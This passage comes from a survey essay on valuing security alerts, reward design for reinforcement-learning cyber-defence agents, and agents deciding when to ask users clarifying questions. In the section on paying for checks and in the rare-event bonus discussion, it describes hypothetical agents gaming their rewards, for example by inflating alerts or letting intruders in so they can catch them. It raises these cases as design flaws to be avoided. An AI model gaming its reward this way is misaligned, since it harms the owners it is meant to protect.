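2. A sensor on each machine reports, with known error rates, whether the attack succeeded. The defender updates its beliefs and divides the remaining money between the machines. A compromised machine that receives X_R takes 1 + ε / (δ + X_R) units of time to recover, where δ stands for existing defences and ε sets how much difference the money makes.

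The cost is the total time machines spend compromised, weighted by each machine's importance. In numerical tests, better sensors led the defender to spend more on prevention and less on cleanup.

Shojaeighadikolaei and colleagues then measure the percentage by which sensors reduce the cost. In their example with two machines and perfect sensors, the reduction was largest when the first machine had about a 10% chance of being compromised, and smaller when that chance was lower or higher. They describe the sensor as most useful against weak but plausible threats, which the defender might otherwise neglect.

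Their theorem doesn't quite match the peak near 10%, because it places the maximum in the limit where the first machine is almost certainly safe. The peak near 10% is more believable, since in that limit nearly all the money goes to the other machine anyway and the sensor can change almost nothing.

An owner deciding what to pay for sensors should also look at the absolute saving, because the percentage can be misleading. Consider an owner with two equally important machines and no existing defences, where ε equals the money available for cleaning up. If each machine has a 10% chance of being compromised, perfect sensors reduce the expected cost from 0.60 to 0.42, a saving of 30%. If each has a 50% chance, they reduce it from 3.0 to 2.5, a saving of only 17%, but nearly three times as much in absolute terms.

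The model also leaves out the interruption a false alarm causes, which is the main harm in the server example. In the model, a false alarm only diverts clean-up money from another machine. With a single machine there is nowhere else to spend that money, so even a perfect sensor is worth nothing. The result therefore applies better to a firm with many computers than to the florist with one server.

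Shojaeighadikolaei and colleagues also assume that attacks on different machines succeed independently and that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence. They leave adaptive attackers to future work, but economists had already studied such attackers in models of a single firm.

### Attackers who react to the detector

A detector can make its owner worse off if attackers change their behaviour in response to it. *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2005) finds that a firm gains from a detector only if its detection rate is above a critical value, which depends on what hackers stand to gain and lose. In a closely related model in *Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies* (Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu, 2007), the detection rate must be at least the hacker's benefit divided by the penalty if caught.

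In their model the firm chooses how often to investigate users, and users choose whether to hack. An alarm only suggests whom to investigate, and an investigation always reveals the truth. Suppose investigating one user costs 1, an undetected intrusion does 12.5 of damage, and catching the intruder recovers 10 of it. The detector raises an alarm for 70% of hackers and 10% of honest users. The model then gives these results, leaving aside any business the firm loses when a user hacks instead of buying:

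| Hacker's benefit as a share of the penalty | Users who hack, without and with the detector | Firm's cost per user, without and with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% and 1.6% | 1.25 and 0.20 |
| 90% | 10% and 25% | 1.25 and 1.63 |

In the first row, hacking stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught exceeds 50%. The firm can reach that level by investigating about 71% of the users who set off an alarm and no one else. The detector makes investigations so efficient that few users still hack.

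In the second row, hackers give up only if the chance of being caught exceeds 90%, but investigating every alarm catches 70% of them. To deter them, the firm would also have to investigate many users who set off no alarm. It has little reason to do so while few of those users are hackers, and users know this. Hacking therefore rises until enough of those users are hackers to make investigating them worthwhile.

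Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu separate these two influences on the detector's value. The *detection effect* is what the firm gains from better-targeted investigations if hackers don't change their behaviour, and is always positive. The *deterrence effect* comes from the change in hacking, and can be negative. If 10% of users hacked regardless of what the firm did, the best use of the detector in the second row would reduce the cost from 1.25 to 0.71, but the increase in hacking more than cancels this gain.

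The result doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because the theorem assumes that getting the information doesn't change the facts, and here the presence of the detector changes how many users hack. Once the number of hackers is settled, reading an alarm can still only help. The firm is worse off because hackers know it has the detector and can predict how the firm will use it.

Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan also show that a detector never has a negative value if the firm configures it optimally for its hackers. In the example, that can mean accepting far more false alarms. On the ROC curve that Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu assume, the detector above could instead be set to detect just over 90% of hackers while raising an alarm for about 51% of honest users. Only about 6% of users would then hack, and the firm's cost would be about 0.74, compared with 1.25 without a detector. An administrator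 who followed Axelsson's advice to reduce false alarms would move the detector further from this lower-cost setting.

The owner's priorities still matter here. *Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2002) presents an earlier version of the model, in which the penalty for hacking grows with the damage. In that version, firms with more to lose are more likely to benefit from a detector, but among the firms that a detector harms, those with more to lose suffer more.

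These models assume that attackers know roughly how the firm has set its detector, can predict how often it investigates, and fear the penalty. A dishonest employee might fit these assumptions. Someone who attacks thousands of small servers from another country may not know what the florist has installed and may have little fear of prosecution. In the 2002 model, hackers whose gain exceeds any penalty they can expect will attack whatever the firm does, and the detector then either reduces the firm's losses or leaves them unchanged. For attackers like these, the fixed-threat calculation is probably a fair guide, and the agent mainly needs to know the owner's cost ratio.

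## Training an agent to give security information its due weight

An agent could calculate what each alert is worth to the owner and act accordingly. An agent trained by reinforcement learning has to learn to weigh alerts this way from its rewards. Its designer can reward it directly for checking alerts or finding intruders, or base rewards only on consequences, such as outages and leaks, so that an alert has value only when it leads to a better action.

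### Paying for checks

Suppose the server agent earns 1 point for each alert it checks and 20 for each intruder it catches. The sensor raises ten alerts a night, and an intruder gets in on one night in a hundred. An agent that checks every alert and catches every intruder earns an average of 10.2 points a night. It could earn about 200 by making the sensor so sensitive that it raises 200 alerts a night. It could earn 30 by leaving a password so weak that an intruder gets in every night, and then catching him. If it fixed the weakness that intruders use now, its earnings would fall to 10.

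Smaller rewards for requesting information do less harm. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that suggests which information to look at when an alert arrives. Records of real analysts at work are scarce, so they trained simulated analysts and had the assistant imitate them. A simulated analyst earned 5 or 10 for a correct verdict and 0.2 for each new kind of information it requested. It lost 0.02 per request, 0.5 for a repeated request and 5 for deciding without any information. Requesting a new kind of information therefore earned a net 0.18 even if it had nothing to do with the alert, so the analysts that the assistant imitated had a reason to look at more than they needed. The harm was limited because the list of kinds was short and repeated requests were heavily penalized, and 13 non-experts classified alerts faster and more accurately with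 the assistant's help.

*I2C-GRPO* (Zloof, Shuster and colleagues, 2026) rewards an agent for the quality of its checks. The agent investigates alerts about denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with traffic. At each step, several language models propose what to look into, and others rank the resulting insights by importance. The agent gets a larger reward for a question that targets a higher-ranked insight. With five insights, the weights are 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1, so a question that targets only the top one gets 45% of the maximum reward. On attack traffic from a different network, the agent raised false alarms 4.9% of the time, compared with 16.4% for GPT-5-mini, a larger general-purpose model.

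That is good evidence that direct rewards can improve final verdicts. But the training never runs the questions, so the agent gets the same reward whether or not the answer would have changed anything. Zloof and colleagues acknowledge that they don't train the agent to decide when to stop asking.

### Paying for consequences

Suppose the server agent loses 1 for a needless shutdown and 500 for a leak. It gets no reward for checking, so it gains nothing from extra alerts or avoidable break-ins. If an alert has a 1% chance of being real, the agent's best choice without a check is to shut down, with an average loss of 0.99. A check that reveals whether the alert is real avoids that whole loss. If the chance is 0.01%, the agent would leave the service running, with an average loss of 0.05, so a check saves only 0.05. If the delay from each check loses the agent 0.1, it should learn to check in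 the first case but not in the second.

The weakness of this design is that the agent has to experience the consequences. Suppose one alert in 1,000 is real, and a leak is 5,000 times as bad as a needless shutdown. If a needless shutdown counts as 1 unit of harm, ignoring an alert causes 5 units on average and responding causes about 1, so the agent should respond. But if it trains on 500 alerts, there is a 61% chance that none of them is real. In that case, it will see harm only from shutting down, so it will learn to ignore alerts. Even if a real alert turns up, the agent finds out how bad a leak is only if it ignores that alert.

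In a simulator, the designer can make attacks more common. If one training alert in ten is real, the odds of an intrusion are 111 times higher than in reality, and an agent with the original penalty would learn to shut down too readily. Dividing the leak penalty by 111, from 5,000 to 45, restores the trade-off. This works for an owner who goes by the average loss, but not for one who cares most about the worst cases, because it replaces rare, large losses with frequent, small ones.

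#### Adding a bonus for rare events

In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to defend a simulated network of 16 machines. They deliberately left damage to three servers (authentication, database and web) out of the reward. The trained agent defended the machines its reward covered, but the three servers suffered about as much damage as they did under an agent that only watched.

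Attacks on these servers were infrequent during training, so the researchers added a bonus for actions that protected them. The agent went from never taking such actions to taking them on about 91% of steps. This share fell sharply on the largest networks, which had up to 61 machines, perhaps because the agent earned the bonus too rarely to learn from it.

The bonus is also a direct reward, so an agent could learn to exploit it. The agent gets the bonus for preventing or repairing damage but gets nothing for a server the attacker never reaches, so an agent that pursued only the bonus would do best to let intruders in and clean up after them. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since the bonus did reduce the damage.

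Mujtaba and colleagues prefer to leave the trained agent alone and adjust its choices afterwards. They mix its action probabilities with those of a second policy that favours the chosen priority:

π = (1 − α) π_reward + α π_priority

The operator can change α during an incident without retraining the agent. With α = 1, the agent took protective actions almost all the time on networks of every size, but did worse on its original reward. Another version sets α to 1 only after an attacker has hit a critical server. This version loses less of the original reward, but it reacts too late to protect a database that someone can copy in one step.

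### What happens when designers guess the penalties

Most simulators for training defence agents come with a long list of penalties and bonuses. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, tested whether these lists help. They used two simulators:

- Yawning Titan, set up as a chain of 2 to 50 machines. The attacker enters at a fixed machine, attacks on 90% of steps and never fails. The defender can scan the network, restore a machine or, in some tests, place a decoy.
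- MiniCAGE, an office network of 13 machines in three sections. The attacker works through the user and enterprise sections towards an operational server, and the defender has 145 possible actions.

The researchers compared *sparse* rewards, which are zero except in a few states, with *dense* rewards, which give feedback on nearly every step. They mainly used PPO, a learning algorithm that improves a policy through small changes, and repeated the tests with DQN, which estimates the value of each action. They did 25 training runs for each set-up, and each trained agent then played 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

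The researchers couldn't use total reward to compare agents that learned from different rewards, so they counted compromised machines instead. They counted both during and at the end of each step and used the higher number, because a defender can repair a machine before the simulator records the break-in. The table gives the average count per step with PPO and the average in the worst 5% of episodes; lower is better.

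| Reward per step | Yawning Titan: average | Yawning Titan: worst 5% | MiniCAGE: average | MiniCAGE: worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse: +1 if the network is safe | 2.69 | 2.87 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Sparse: −1 for a disaster | 10.29 | 10.90 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Sparse: both of these | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Dense: −1 per compromised machine | 6.29 | 6.60 | not tested | not tested |
| Dense: detailed penalties | 6.21 | 6.52 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

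In the Yawning Titan simulator, "safe" means that no machines are compromised, and a disaster is the loss of every machine. In MiniCAGE, "safe" means that no machines are compromised and the attacker is confined to the user section. A disaster there is an attack that disrupts the operational server.

In Yawning Titan, the two sparse rewards that included +1 for safety did much better than the dense rewards and trained more reliably. With 50 machines and the attacker moving first, all 25 runs with each of these two rewards found the best possible policy. No run with a dense reward did so when decoys were available, and at most 4 of 25 did without decoys. When the order of moves was random, every reward led to worse results, but these two kept their lead. Results with DQN were similar overall, though a dense reward did best when the defender moved first.

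The MiniCAGE results are more mixed. Sparse rewards gave slightly better average results than detailed penalties, but their bad episodes were worse and their results varied more from run to run.

#### The measure contains a priority too

Counting compromised machines makes the comparison independent of any one reward, but it gives every machine equal weight. In MiniCAGE, the attacker disrupted the operational server 0.28 times per episode against the agent with the +1 reward and 0.03 times against the agent with detailed penalties.

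Which agent is better therefore depends on how bad the owner considers a disruption. Over 100 steps, the first agent's count adds up to 129 and the second's to 141. If one disruption is as bad as K steps with a compromised machine, their totals become 129 + 0.28K and 141 + 0.03K. The first agent is better when K is below 48, and the second when K is above 48. An owner who depends on that server might well put K in the hundreds.

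Sparse rewards also don't penalise the disruption that defending can cause. In Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first, the agents with a +1 in their reward restored a machine on all 100 steps. If restoring means taking a machine offline, a firm with one server would have it offline the whole time. In MiniCAGE, the agents with a +1 restored less often than the agent with detailed penalties (66 and 75 times, compared with 86), even though nothing in their reward discouraged it. Bates and colleagues count this in favour of sparse rewards, but the result depends on that network, so an owner who dreads outages shouldn't rely on it.

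#### Advice for a designer

The detailed penalties in these simulators are mostly guesses. Yawning Titan's original reward subtracts 10 for isolating a machine and adds 0.5 for doing nothing, and Bates and colleagues found no clear justification for these values. They also describe their own penalty for using a decoy as arbitrary.

Such guesses can distort behaviour in ways that are hard to foresee. In MiniCAGE, restoring a machine carries a penalty of 1, the same as leaving an enterprise machine compromised for one step or a user machine compromised for ten. The agent therefore made 57 of its 86 restores on enterprise machines and only 16 on user machines, although the attacker has to pass through the user machines first.

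A designer who knows nothing about the owner's priorities is probably better off rewarding a safe network than inventing a dozen penalties. But the study compared sparse rewards only with guessed penalties, so it gives no reason to ignore numbers the owner supplies. Omitting a penalty for outages is also a guess, because it sets that penalty to zero.

The study doesn't test rare attacks either. The +1 reward works when an attacker is almost always active, because the agent loses it whenever its defence fails. With one attack in 10,000 steps, an agent that did nothing could collect the reward for thousands of steps. The reward for disasters alone has a related problem, because disasters become less common as the defence improves, which leaves the agent less to learn from.

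### Getting the numbers from the defender

*Adversarial risk analysis* can replace such guesses. An analyst asks a defender what she values and believes, and treats the attacker as another decision-maker whose aims the defender knows only roughly. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to a Spanish document-management firm with 60 staff and 90 computers, using simplified and disguised data.

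1. **List the assets and value them.** The firm put its premises at €5 million, its computers at €200,000 and its market share at €1.5 million in profit over the coming year.
2. **List the threats and defences.** The threats were fire, viruses and a competitor who might flood the firm's site with traffic. The firm could choose from 40 combinations of defences and four insurance options.
3. **Estimate the probabilities.** Fire-brigade records gave a 2.2% annual chance of fire. Where no data existed, experts supplied a range, such as how long a fire would last with an alarm system.
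4. **Elicit the attitude to risk.** The firm was indifferent between a sure loss of €2.66 million and an even chance of losing nothing or €7 million.
5. **Model the attacker.** The competitor gains the customers that the firm loses, pays €792 per attack and faces a large cost if caught. The firm doesn't know exactly how he weighs these, so the analysts drew 1,000 possible competitors at random and worked out how many attacks each would launch. The shares became the firm's probabilities. With no protection, every simulated competitor attacked at least 18 times. With the strongest protection, none attacked.
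6. **Choose the defences with the highest expected utility.** These were the strongest traffic protection, a firewall, a fire alarm system and comprehensive insurance. By the firm's utility function, this package is as good as a sure loss of about €20,000, and the worst is as bad as one of about €825,000.

In the fourth step, Rios Insua and colleagues mistakenly describe the firm as risk averse. The gamble loses €3.5 million on average, so a firm that would pay only €2.66 million to avoid it is risk seeking. The error probably didn't affect the insurance decision, because the policy costs about €500 and would pay out roughly €19,000 a year on average for fire alone. In a closer decision, the same error could lead an agent to take risks that a risk-averse owner would reject. Reading the implied choice back to her ("so you would rather take the gamble than lose €3 million for certain?") would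 be an easy way to catch the error.

The case study measures everything in money. The general framework also allows a *multi-attribute utility function*, which scores confidentiality, integrity and availability together. The server owner needs something like this because she has no market price for her customers' privacy.

#### From an answer to a reward

The simplest place for an elicited number is a weight. *CSLE* (2026), a platform for training defence agents, gives the defender this reward at each step, summed over the machines:

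η × (usefulness of the service) − (cost of intrusion and of defensive actions)

If costs are in euros and usefulness is in hours of service, η is how many euros an hour of service is worth to the owner. A florist might value an hour at €50 in January and €400 in the week before Mother's Day.

A risk attitude is harder to include because the firm's utility function applies to its total loss for the year, not to each step. One solution is to keep a running total and make each step's reward the change in utility, u(total after) − u(total before). Without discounting, these changes add up to the utility of the final total, apart from a constant. The agent also needs to observe the running total, since the same loss can change utility by different amounts depending on earlier losses. On the firm's curve, the first million euros lost reduces utility by 0.21 and the sixth by 0.10, which is another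 sign that the curve is risk seeking.

The beliefs about the attacker belong in the simulator, not the reward. They determine how often attacks should occur, and therefore how much the designer has to correct the penalties after making attacks more common than that in training.

### Learning the reward from analysts

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 train a defence agent with a reward learned from the preferences of the people it protects or works with. The closest examples concern which alerts to look at first. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes systems that learn a reward model from analysts' choices between rankings of alerts. It considers one of them, L2DHF, the most complete, and lists reward hacking and disagreement between analysts among the unsolved problems.

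For agents that act on a network, researchers have more often turned to language models. *Ask the Expert* (2026) consults one during training and converts its advice into bonuses. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025), a language model rewrites a reward table that was made with guidance from human experts. A language model may contain a lot of information about attacks, but it has none about how the agent's owner weighs a leak against an outage. *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) infers preferences from behaviour, but only those of attackers. Even the weights that Mujtaba and colleagues use to measure overall damage (0.6 for confidentiality and 0.2 each for integrity and availability) come from an earlier paper.

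A proper test would need people with a real stake in the systems being defended. Aref and Wei (2026), in *Bounded Reasoning*, had participants defend simulated cloud assets against a learning attacker. That setting would be convenient, but the game supplied the payoffs. Researchers would need to recruit system owners, or analysts who answer to them, and ask each to weigh an outage against a leak in imagined incidents. They could then train one agent on each person's answers, one on the simulator's default penalties and one on a sparse reward, and test all three with attacks at a realistic rate. The same people would judge the agents' behaviour in new incidents without knowing which agent was which, and answer some of the original questions again a few weeks later.

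The sample should include users with opposite priorities, such as the florist and the clinic. If their agents respond to the same alert in the same way, either the questions did not reveal how the users' priorities differ or the training did not make the agents act on that difference.

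## Deciding during a task whether to ask or act

Interviews and training can't cover everything an owner will later ask for. Before a holiday, she might write to the server agent, "Lock things down while I'm away." She could want it to tighten the logins but let the shop keep taking orders, or to close the shop until she gets back. The agent has to decide whether to ask her or act on its best guess. If it uses a language model, it can estimate during the task how useful a question would be.

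### Estimating the value of a question

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, describe an agent of this kind, called REVOIR. The agent that Dong and colleagues built works in much the same way, and neither needs any extra training:

1. List possible intents behind the request. REVOIR's language model proposes five.
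2. Give each intent a weight.
3. Write several candidate questions.
4. Predict how the user would answer each question under each intent, with the language model playing the user.
5. For each predicted answer, revise the weights and score the best available action.
6. Average these scores, then subtract the score of acting now and the cost of asking. If the best question comes out above zero, ask it. Otherwise, act.

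Suppose the server agent puts 70% weight on "tighten the logins" and 30% on "close the shop". Tightening the logins scores 10 if that is what the owner meant and 2 if she wanted the shop closed. Closing the shop scores 10 if she meant it and −20 if she didn't. If the agent acts now, it would tighten the logins and score 7.6 on average. If it first asks whether customers should still be able to order, it can score 10 either way, so the question is worth 2.4. Asking is worthwhile if interrupting her takes 1 point off the score, but not if it takes off 3.

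Much depends on the weights. Dong and colleagues ask the language model for probabilities directly. REVOIR has the model rate from 0 to 10 how consistent each intent is with the conversation, then divides each rating by the total. But an unlikely explanation can be perfectly consistent with the evidence. An agent that weighed explanations for an alert this way could commit the base-rate fallacy again, rating a break-in and a badly written backup script 9 each, and so giving each a 50% probability, even if the script causes 99 alerts in 100.

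The simulation also takes computing time. With a small model and the tightest limit on message length, REVOIR used about 10,600 tokens (words or parts of words) per request, compared with 2,600 for an ordinary reasoning agent.

### Why confidence is not enough

A simpler agent asks until its confidence in its best guess passes a threshold, such as 90%. At that point even a perfect answer can correct only the remaining 10% of cases, so it is worth at most 0.1 if a right guess earns 1, and at most 1 if a right guess earns 10. With a fixed threshold, the agent stops asking at the same confidence in both situations.

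Dong and colleagues built a test around this difference with two games. In one, the agent identifies one of 100 animals by asking yes-or-no questions, and a correct guess earns a reward of 1. In the other, it diagnoses one of 15 diseases, starting from real conversations between doctors and patients, and a correct diagnosis earns a reward of 10.

In one medical example and one animal-guessing game, each question carried a penalty of 0.05. In the medical example, an agent with a 90% confidence threshold stopped after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. The value-of-information agent estimated that another question was still worth 0.70, so it continued and diagnosed constipation after the thirteenth. In the animal game, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions, only 55% confident, and correctly guessed an alpaca. The threshold agent took 17 questions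 to reach the same answer. These examples are illustrations, so they don't show how often the two rules differ.

#### Checking the headline results

The study covers two more domains. In one, the agent sees which flights a user chose in five earlier rounds and predicts which of three new flights she will prefer. In the other, it shops online from instructions that have had details removed, such as "buy a t-shirt". Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, with gains of up to 1.36. The alternatives included asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, and stopping at various confidence thresholds.

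The 1.36 comes from a single setting, in which the model Gemini-2.5-Flash played the two guessing games at a cost of 0.05 per question:

| Cost per question | Best alternative | Value of information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

(Similar scores in the paper's appendix fit a total over ten animal games and one diagnosis, which would make 20 the maximum.)

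The appendix also reports the setting with the 1.36 gain, but its scores are 4.05 and 3.79, a gain of only 0.26, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The paper's text also gives a much larger gap for GPT-4.1 at a cost of 0.01, 14.14 against 11.49, but only over confidence thresholds. Asking up to 20 questions every time scored 14.40, slightly more than the value-of-information agent, which needed about 12 questions per animal.

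The paper doesn't list the 20 conditions either. Value of information falls short in two of the five rows above and in three of the appendix's twelve combinations of task, model and cost, though two of those three shortfalls are 0.02 or less. The figure of 18 may count small shortfalls as matches. Even so, the comparison favored the alternatives by using whichever threshold or number of questions turned out best, which an agent with a new user wouldn't know in advance.

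The bottom rows of the table are more worrying. At a cost of 0.20, the agent would have done better to ask nothing. Its probabilities were probably wrong, and it overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues found that the models' stated probabilities matched their accuracy fairly well for animals but less well for diseases, where the stakes were ten times higher. Looking only one question ahead can't explain the poor result, because, judged by the agent's own probabilities, that shortcut makes it ask too few questions.

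### Acting first and accepting a correction

A user can often look at the result of an agent's action and say, "No, I meant the other one," but many methods for deciding when to ask assume that the conversation ends once the agent acts. REVOIR allows for such corrections by treating the conversation as an *assistance game*, in which the user and the agent share a reward function but only the user knows her intent. The reward is how well the result fits that intent, minus penalties for things such as reading questions and writing replies. Acting, like asking, can then give the agent information, because the user may correct the result.

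In the old-files example, a perfect answer was worth 5 because there was a 5% chance that it would prevent a loss of 100. Now suppose deleted files go to a recycle bin, so a mistaken deletion loses only 2, for the nuisance of restoring them. The answer is then worth 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. If asking a question is a burden of 1, the agent should ask in the first case and delete the files without asking in the second.

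A mistake can be easily corrected only if the user notices it in time. Suppose the bin empties after 30 days, and there is an even chance that she won't look for the files until after that. A mistaken deletion then loses 51 on average and the answer is worth 2.55, so the agent should ask first.

During a possible break-in, it might make sense for the agent to cut a service for ten minutes while it waits for the owner's reply. She would lose some orders but could restart the service, whereas she couldn't retrieve a database that an intruder had copied. REVOIR can't yet plan this way, because it isn't designed to mix questions freely with actions that leave the task unfinished.

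#### Does the agent use corrections sensibly?

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. The agent's first answer was final in one condition, while a simulated user could correct it in the other. The table gives averages per conversation with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Questions, if the answer is final | Questions, if the user can correct | Corrections |
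|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, shortest messages | 1.94 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| REVOIR, longest messages | 5.57 | 2.58 | 1.27 |
| Ask until uncertainty is low | 3.86 | 9.91 | 1.95 |
| Ordinary reasoning agent | 3.80 | 4.45 | 0.64 |

"Shortest" and "longest" refer to how many words the user is willing to read and write before a message becomes a burden. At every setting, REVOIR asked fewer questions when the user could correct it, while the other methods asked more. Its total number of questions and corrections also fell at six of the seven settings, but rose slightly at the shortest, from 1.94 to 2.24.

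The savings in effort are clearer than the gains in quality. On a scale from 0 to 1, REVOIR's answers scored 0.54–0.55 when they were final and 0.56–0.57 with corrections. Answering without asking any questions scored 0.49, and a model that had seen the right answer and only rephrased it scored 0.62.

REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the weight of the most likely intent. If two intents have weights of 70% and 30%, the estimate is 30%, regardless of the action. This may be reasonable for a film question, where the user sees the answer immediately, but it would be too high for a server setting that the user might never check.

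These tests also included nothing irreversible. A bad answer scored zero at worst, and the only penalty was for long messages, so a mistake could only waste the user's time. To make REVOIR cautious about leaks, a designer would have to give leaks a large negative score.

#### Fewer questions about breakfast

A second test used a simulated household with more than 230 objects. The agent had to prepare breakfast for a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of this user's preferences after asking about two questions. An agent that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied about 44% and asked nearly ten.

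The 59% came from a condition in which the examples included the profile of the user being served. For new users the figure was 56%. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 50–52%, about the same as an agent that asked 22 questions, but REVOIR asked only two.

How the agent represented its uncertainty made an even larger difference. The best versions kept a separate probability for each preference, such as 80% for non-dairy milk and 30% for drinks first. Without examples, versions that compared whole preference profiles satisfied 33–36% of preferences, no better than ordinary prompting.

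#### More reasoning, fewer questions

More reasoning may not help a model work out when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" level, it asked very few questions, and its answers didn't improve steadily. Other models showed similar trends. The researchers suggest that the extra reasoning goes into writing a better answer instead of considering whether the model has understood the request.

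Given more time to reason, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often listed an answer for every interpretation of a question, such as each actor who had played Santa, and outscored every method that asked questions. The scoring didn't penalise long answers. Covering every interpretation can be a sensible way to answer a question, but it doesn't work when an agent has to choose between incompatible actions, such as closing a shop or keeping it open.

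### Asking now for the sake of later tasks

An agent that works for the same person for months can reuse her answers. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline seat preference. Knowing it improves each booking by 0.05, but asking carries a penalty of 0.15. An agent that considers only the current booking never asks, because asking appears to give a net loss of 0.10. Over four bookings, though, the answer would have brought a total improvement of 0.20, which is more than the penalty.

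The same applies to the earlier question about slow nights. It was useless during a break-in, but an agent that schedules the backups could use the answer every night.

Wang and colleagues' method values a question by estimating how much the answer would improve several kinds of task and how often each kind will come up. It subtracts the effort of answering and a penalty for *disclosure risk*, the possible harm from revealing personal information. A language model suggests which unknown preferences to consider and forecasts future tasks, while ordinary code calculates the gains on sample tasks.

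They tested it on 180 invented users with ten tasks each, including some involving flights, restaurants and meetings. *Net utility* is the total value of the completed tasks minus the weighted costs of effort and disclosure.

| Method | Questions | Net utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 | 6.29 |
| Ask everything | 13.5 | 4.92 |
| Value answers for the current task only | 2.0 | 6.66 |
| Value answers for later tasks | 3.7 | 6.76 |
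| Plan with the hidden answers and future tasks known | 2.1 | 7.06 |

The advantage over considering only the current task was small and not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.06). It was larger (0.26, p = 0.02) over 20 tasks among users with at least one preference that was worth learning only because it would be used repeatedly.

Removing the effort penalty from the calculation led the agent to ask 1.79 times as many questions. It completed the tasks slightly better, but net utility fell by 0.257. Removing the disclosure risk penalty changed which questions the agent asked and raised the average risk penalty from 0.058 to 0.092, but had no significant effect on net utility. The lack of a significant effect is weak evidence against counting the risk, because the simulated users refused every highly sensitive question.

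The method was not very good at telling valuable questions from less valuable ones. The rank correlation between predicted and actual value was only 0.215, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Consistent with this, in the 20-task test the method learned 80% of the preferences that were useful only through reuse, while the planner that knew the answers and future tasks chose to learn 45%. Better forecasts of future tasks may not help, since assuming that all kinds of task were equally likely worked as well as the language model's predictions.

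### What a question can give away

In Wang and colleagues' tests, disclosure counts as a loss only when the user answers a question. If she refuses, she loses only the effort of reading it. But a question can itself expose sensitive information. If the agent asks a clinic's owner, "Is the new account copying patient records yours?", anyone who sees her phone can learn that the clinic may have a breach. An intruder reading her email would also learn that the agent has noticed.

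The agent can count this risk against asking. Suppose an answer is worth 5 to the owner and, if the agent emails the question, there is a 2% chance that an intruder reads it and does an extra 300 of damage. The expected damage is 6, so the agent shouldn't ask by email, but it could still telephone her.

Her answers can be dangerous too, because the agent stores them. If she says to keep the service running unless more than 500 records are at risk, an attacker who finds that answer learns that he can probably steal up to 500 without the agent shutting the service down. The agent should therefore protect a record of her priorities as carefully as it protects a password. Wang and colleagues recommend that users consent to being asked and can see, edit and delete what the agent has learned. Dong and colleagues add that users should be free to decline a question, and that agents should collect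 no more information than they need.

### Who supplied the answers and the scores?

None of the three studies tested its agent with real users. The researchers also chose how to discourage questions, with either a fixed penalty or a limit on words, so the results don't show whether people would find the number of questions reasonable. Dong and colleagues penalize the tenth question as much as the first, though a real user may be losing patience by then.

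Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested a less cooperative simulated user, who gave replies such as "Just go with your best guess" 20% of the time. REVOIR did not account for such replies but still gave the most accurate answers when its first answer was final. The researchers also asked nine people to read finished conversations and judge whether the last answer would have satisfied them. The people's verdicts matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 conversations. A simulated user who accepted every answer would have matched in 74, because people were satisfied in that many.

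The simulated user rejected 18 answers, ten of which people would have accepted, and it accepted seven of the 15 that people rejected. Real users might therefore correct the agent less often than the simulation suggests, and about different things.

Language models also did some of the scoring. In Dong and colleagues' shopping test, GPT-4o rated how well each purchase matched the intended product. A model graded REVOIR's answers to ambiguous questions, and when people preferred one of two answers, its scores agreed with them in 41 of 57 cases. REVOIR predicts how good its answers will be using criteria similar to the grader's, so it may partly be optimizing for the grader's scores. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating utility exactly from each invented user's profile, which is possible only because they wrote the profiles.

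For the server, the scores in the agent's calculation matter most. A language model can probably judge whether an answer about a film is complete, but it would need the owner's earlier answers to score how bad a leak is compared with an outage.

### Unlikely intents and averages

All three methods average over outcomes, so they can undervalue an answer that a cautious user would want the agent to get. In the file example without a recycle bin, a perfect answer at p = 5% is worth 9.0 to a user who squares probabilities, compared with 5 when outcomes are averaged. If the burden of asking were 7, an agent that used the average would delete the files even though she would want it to ask.

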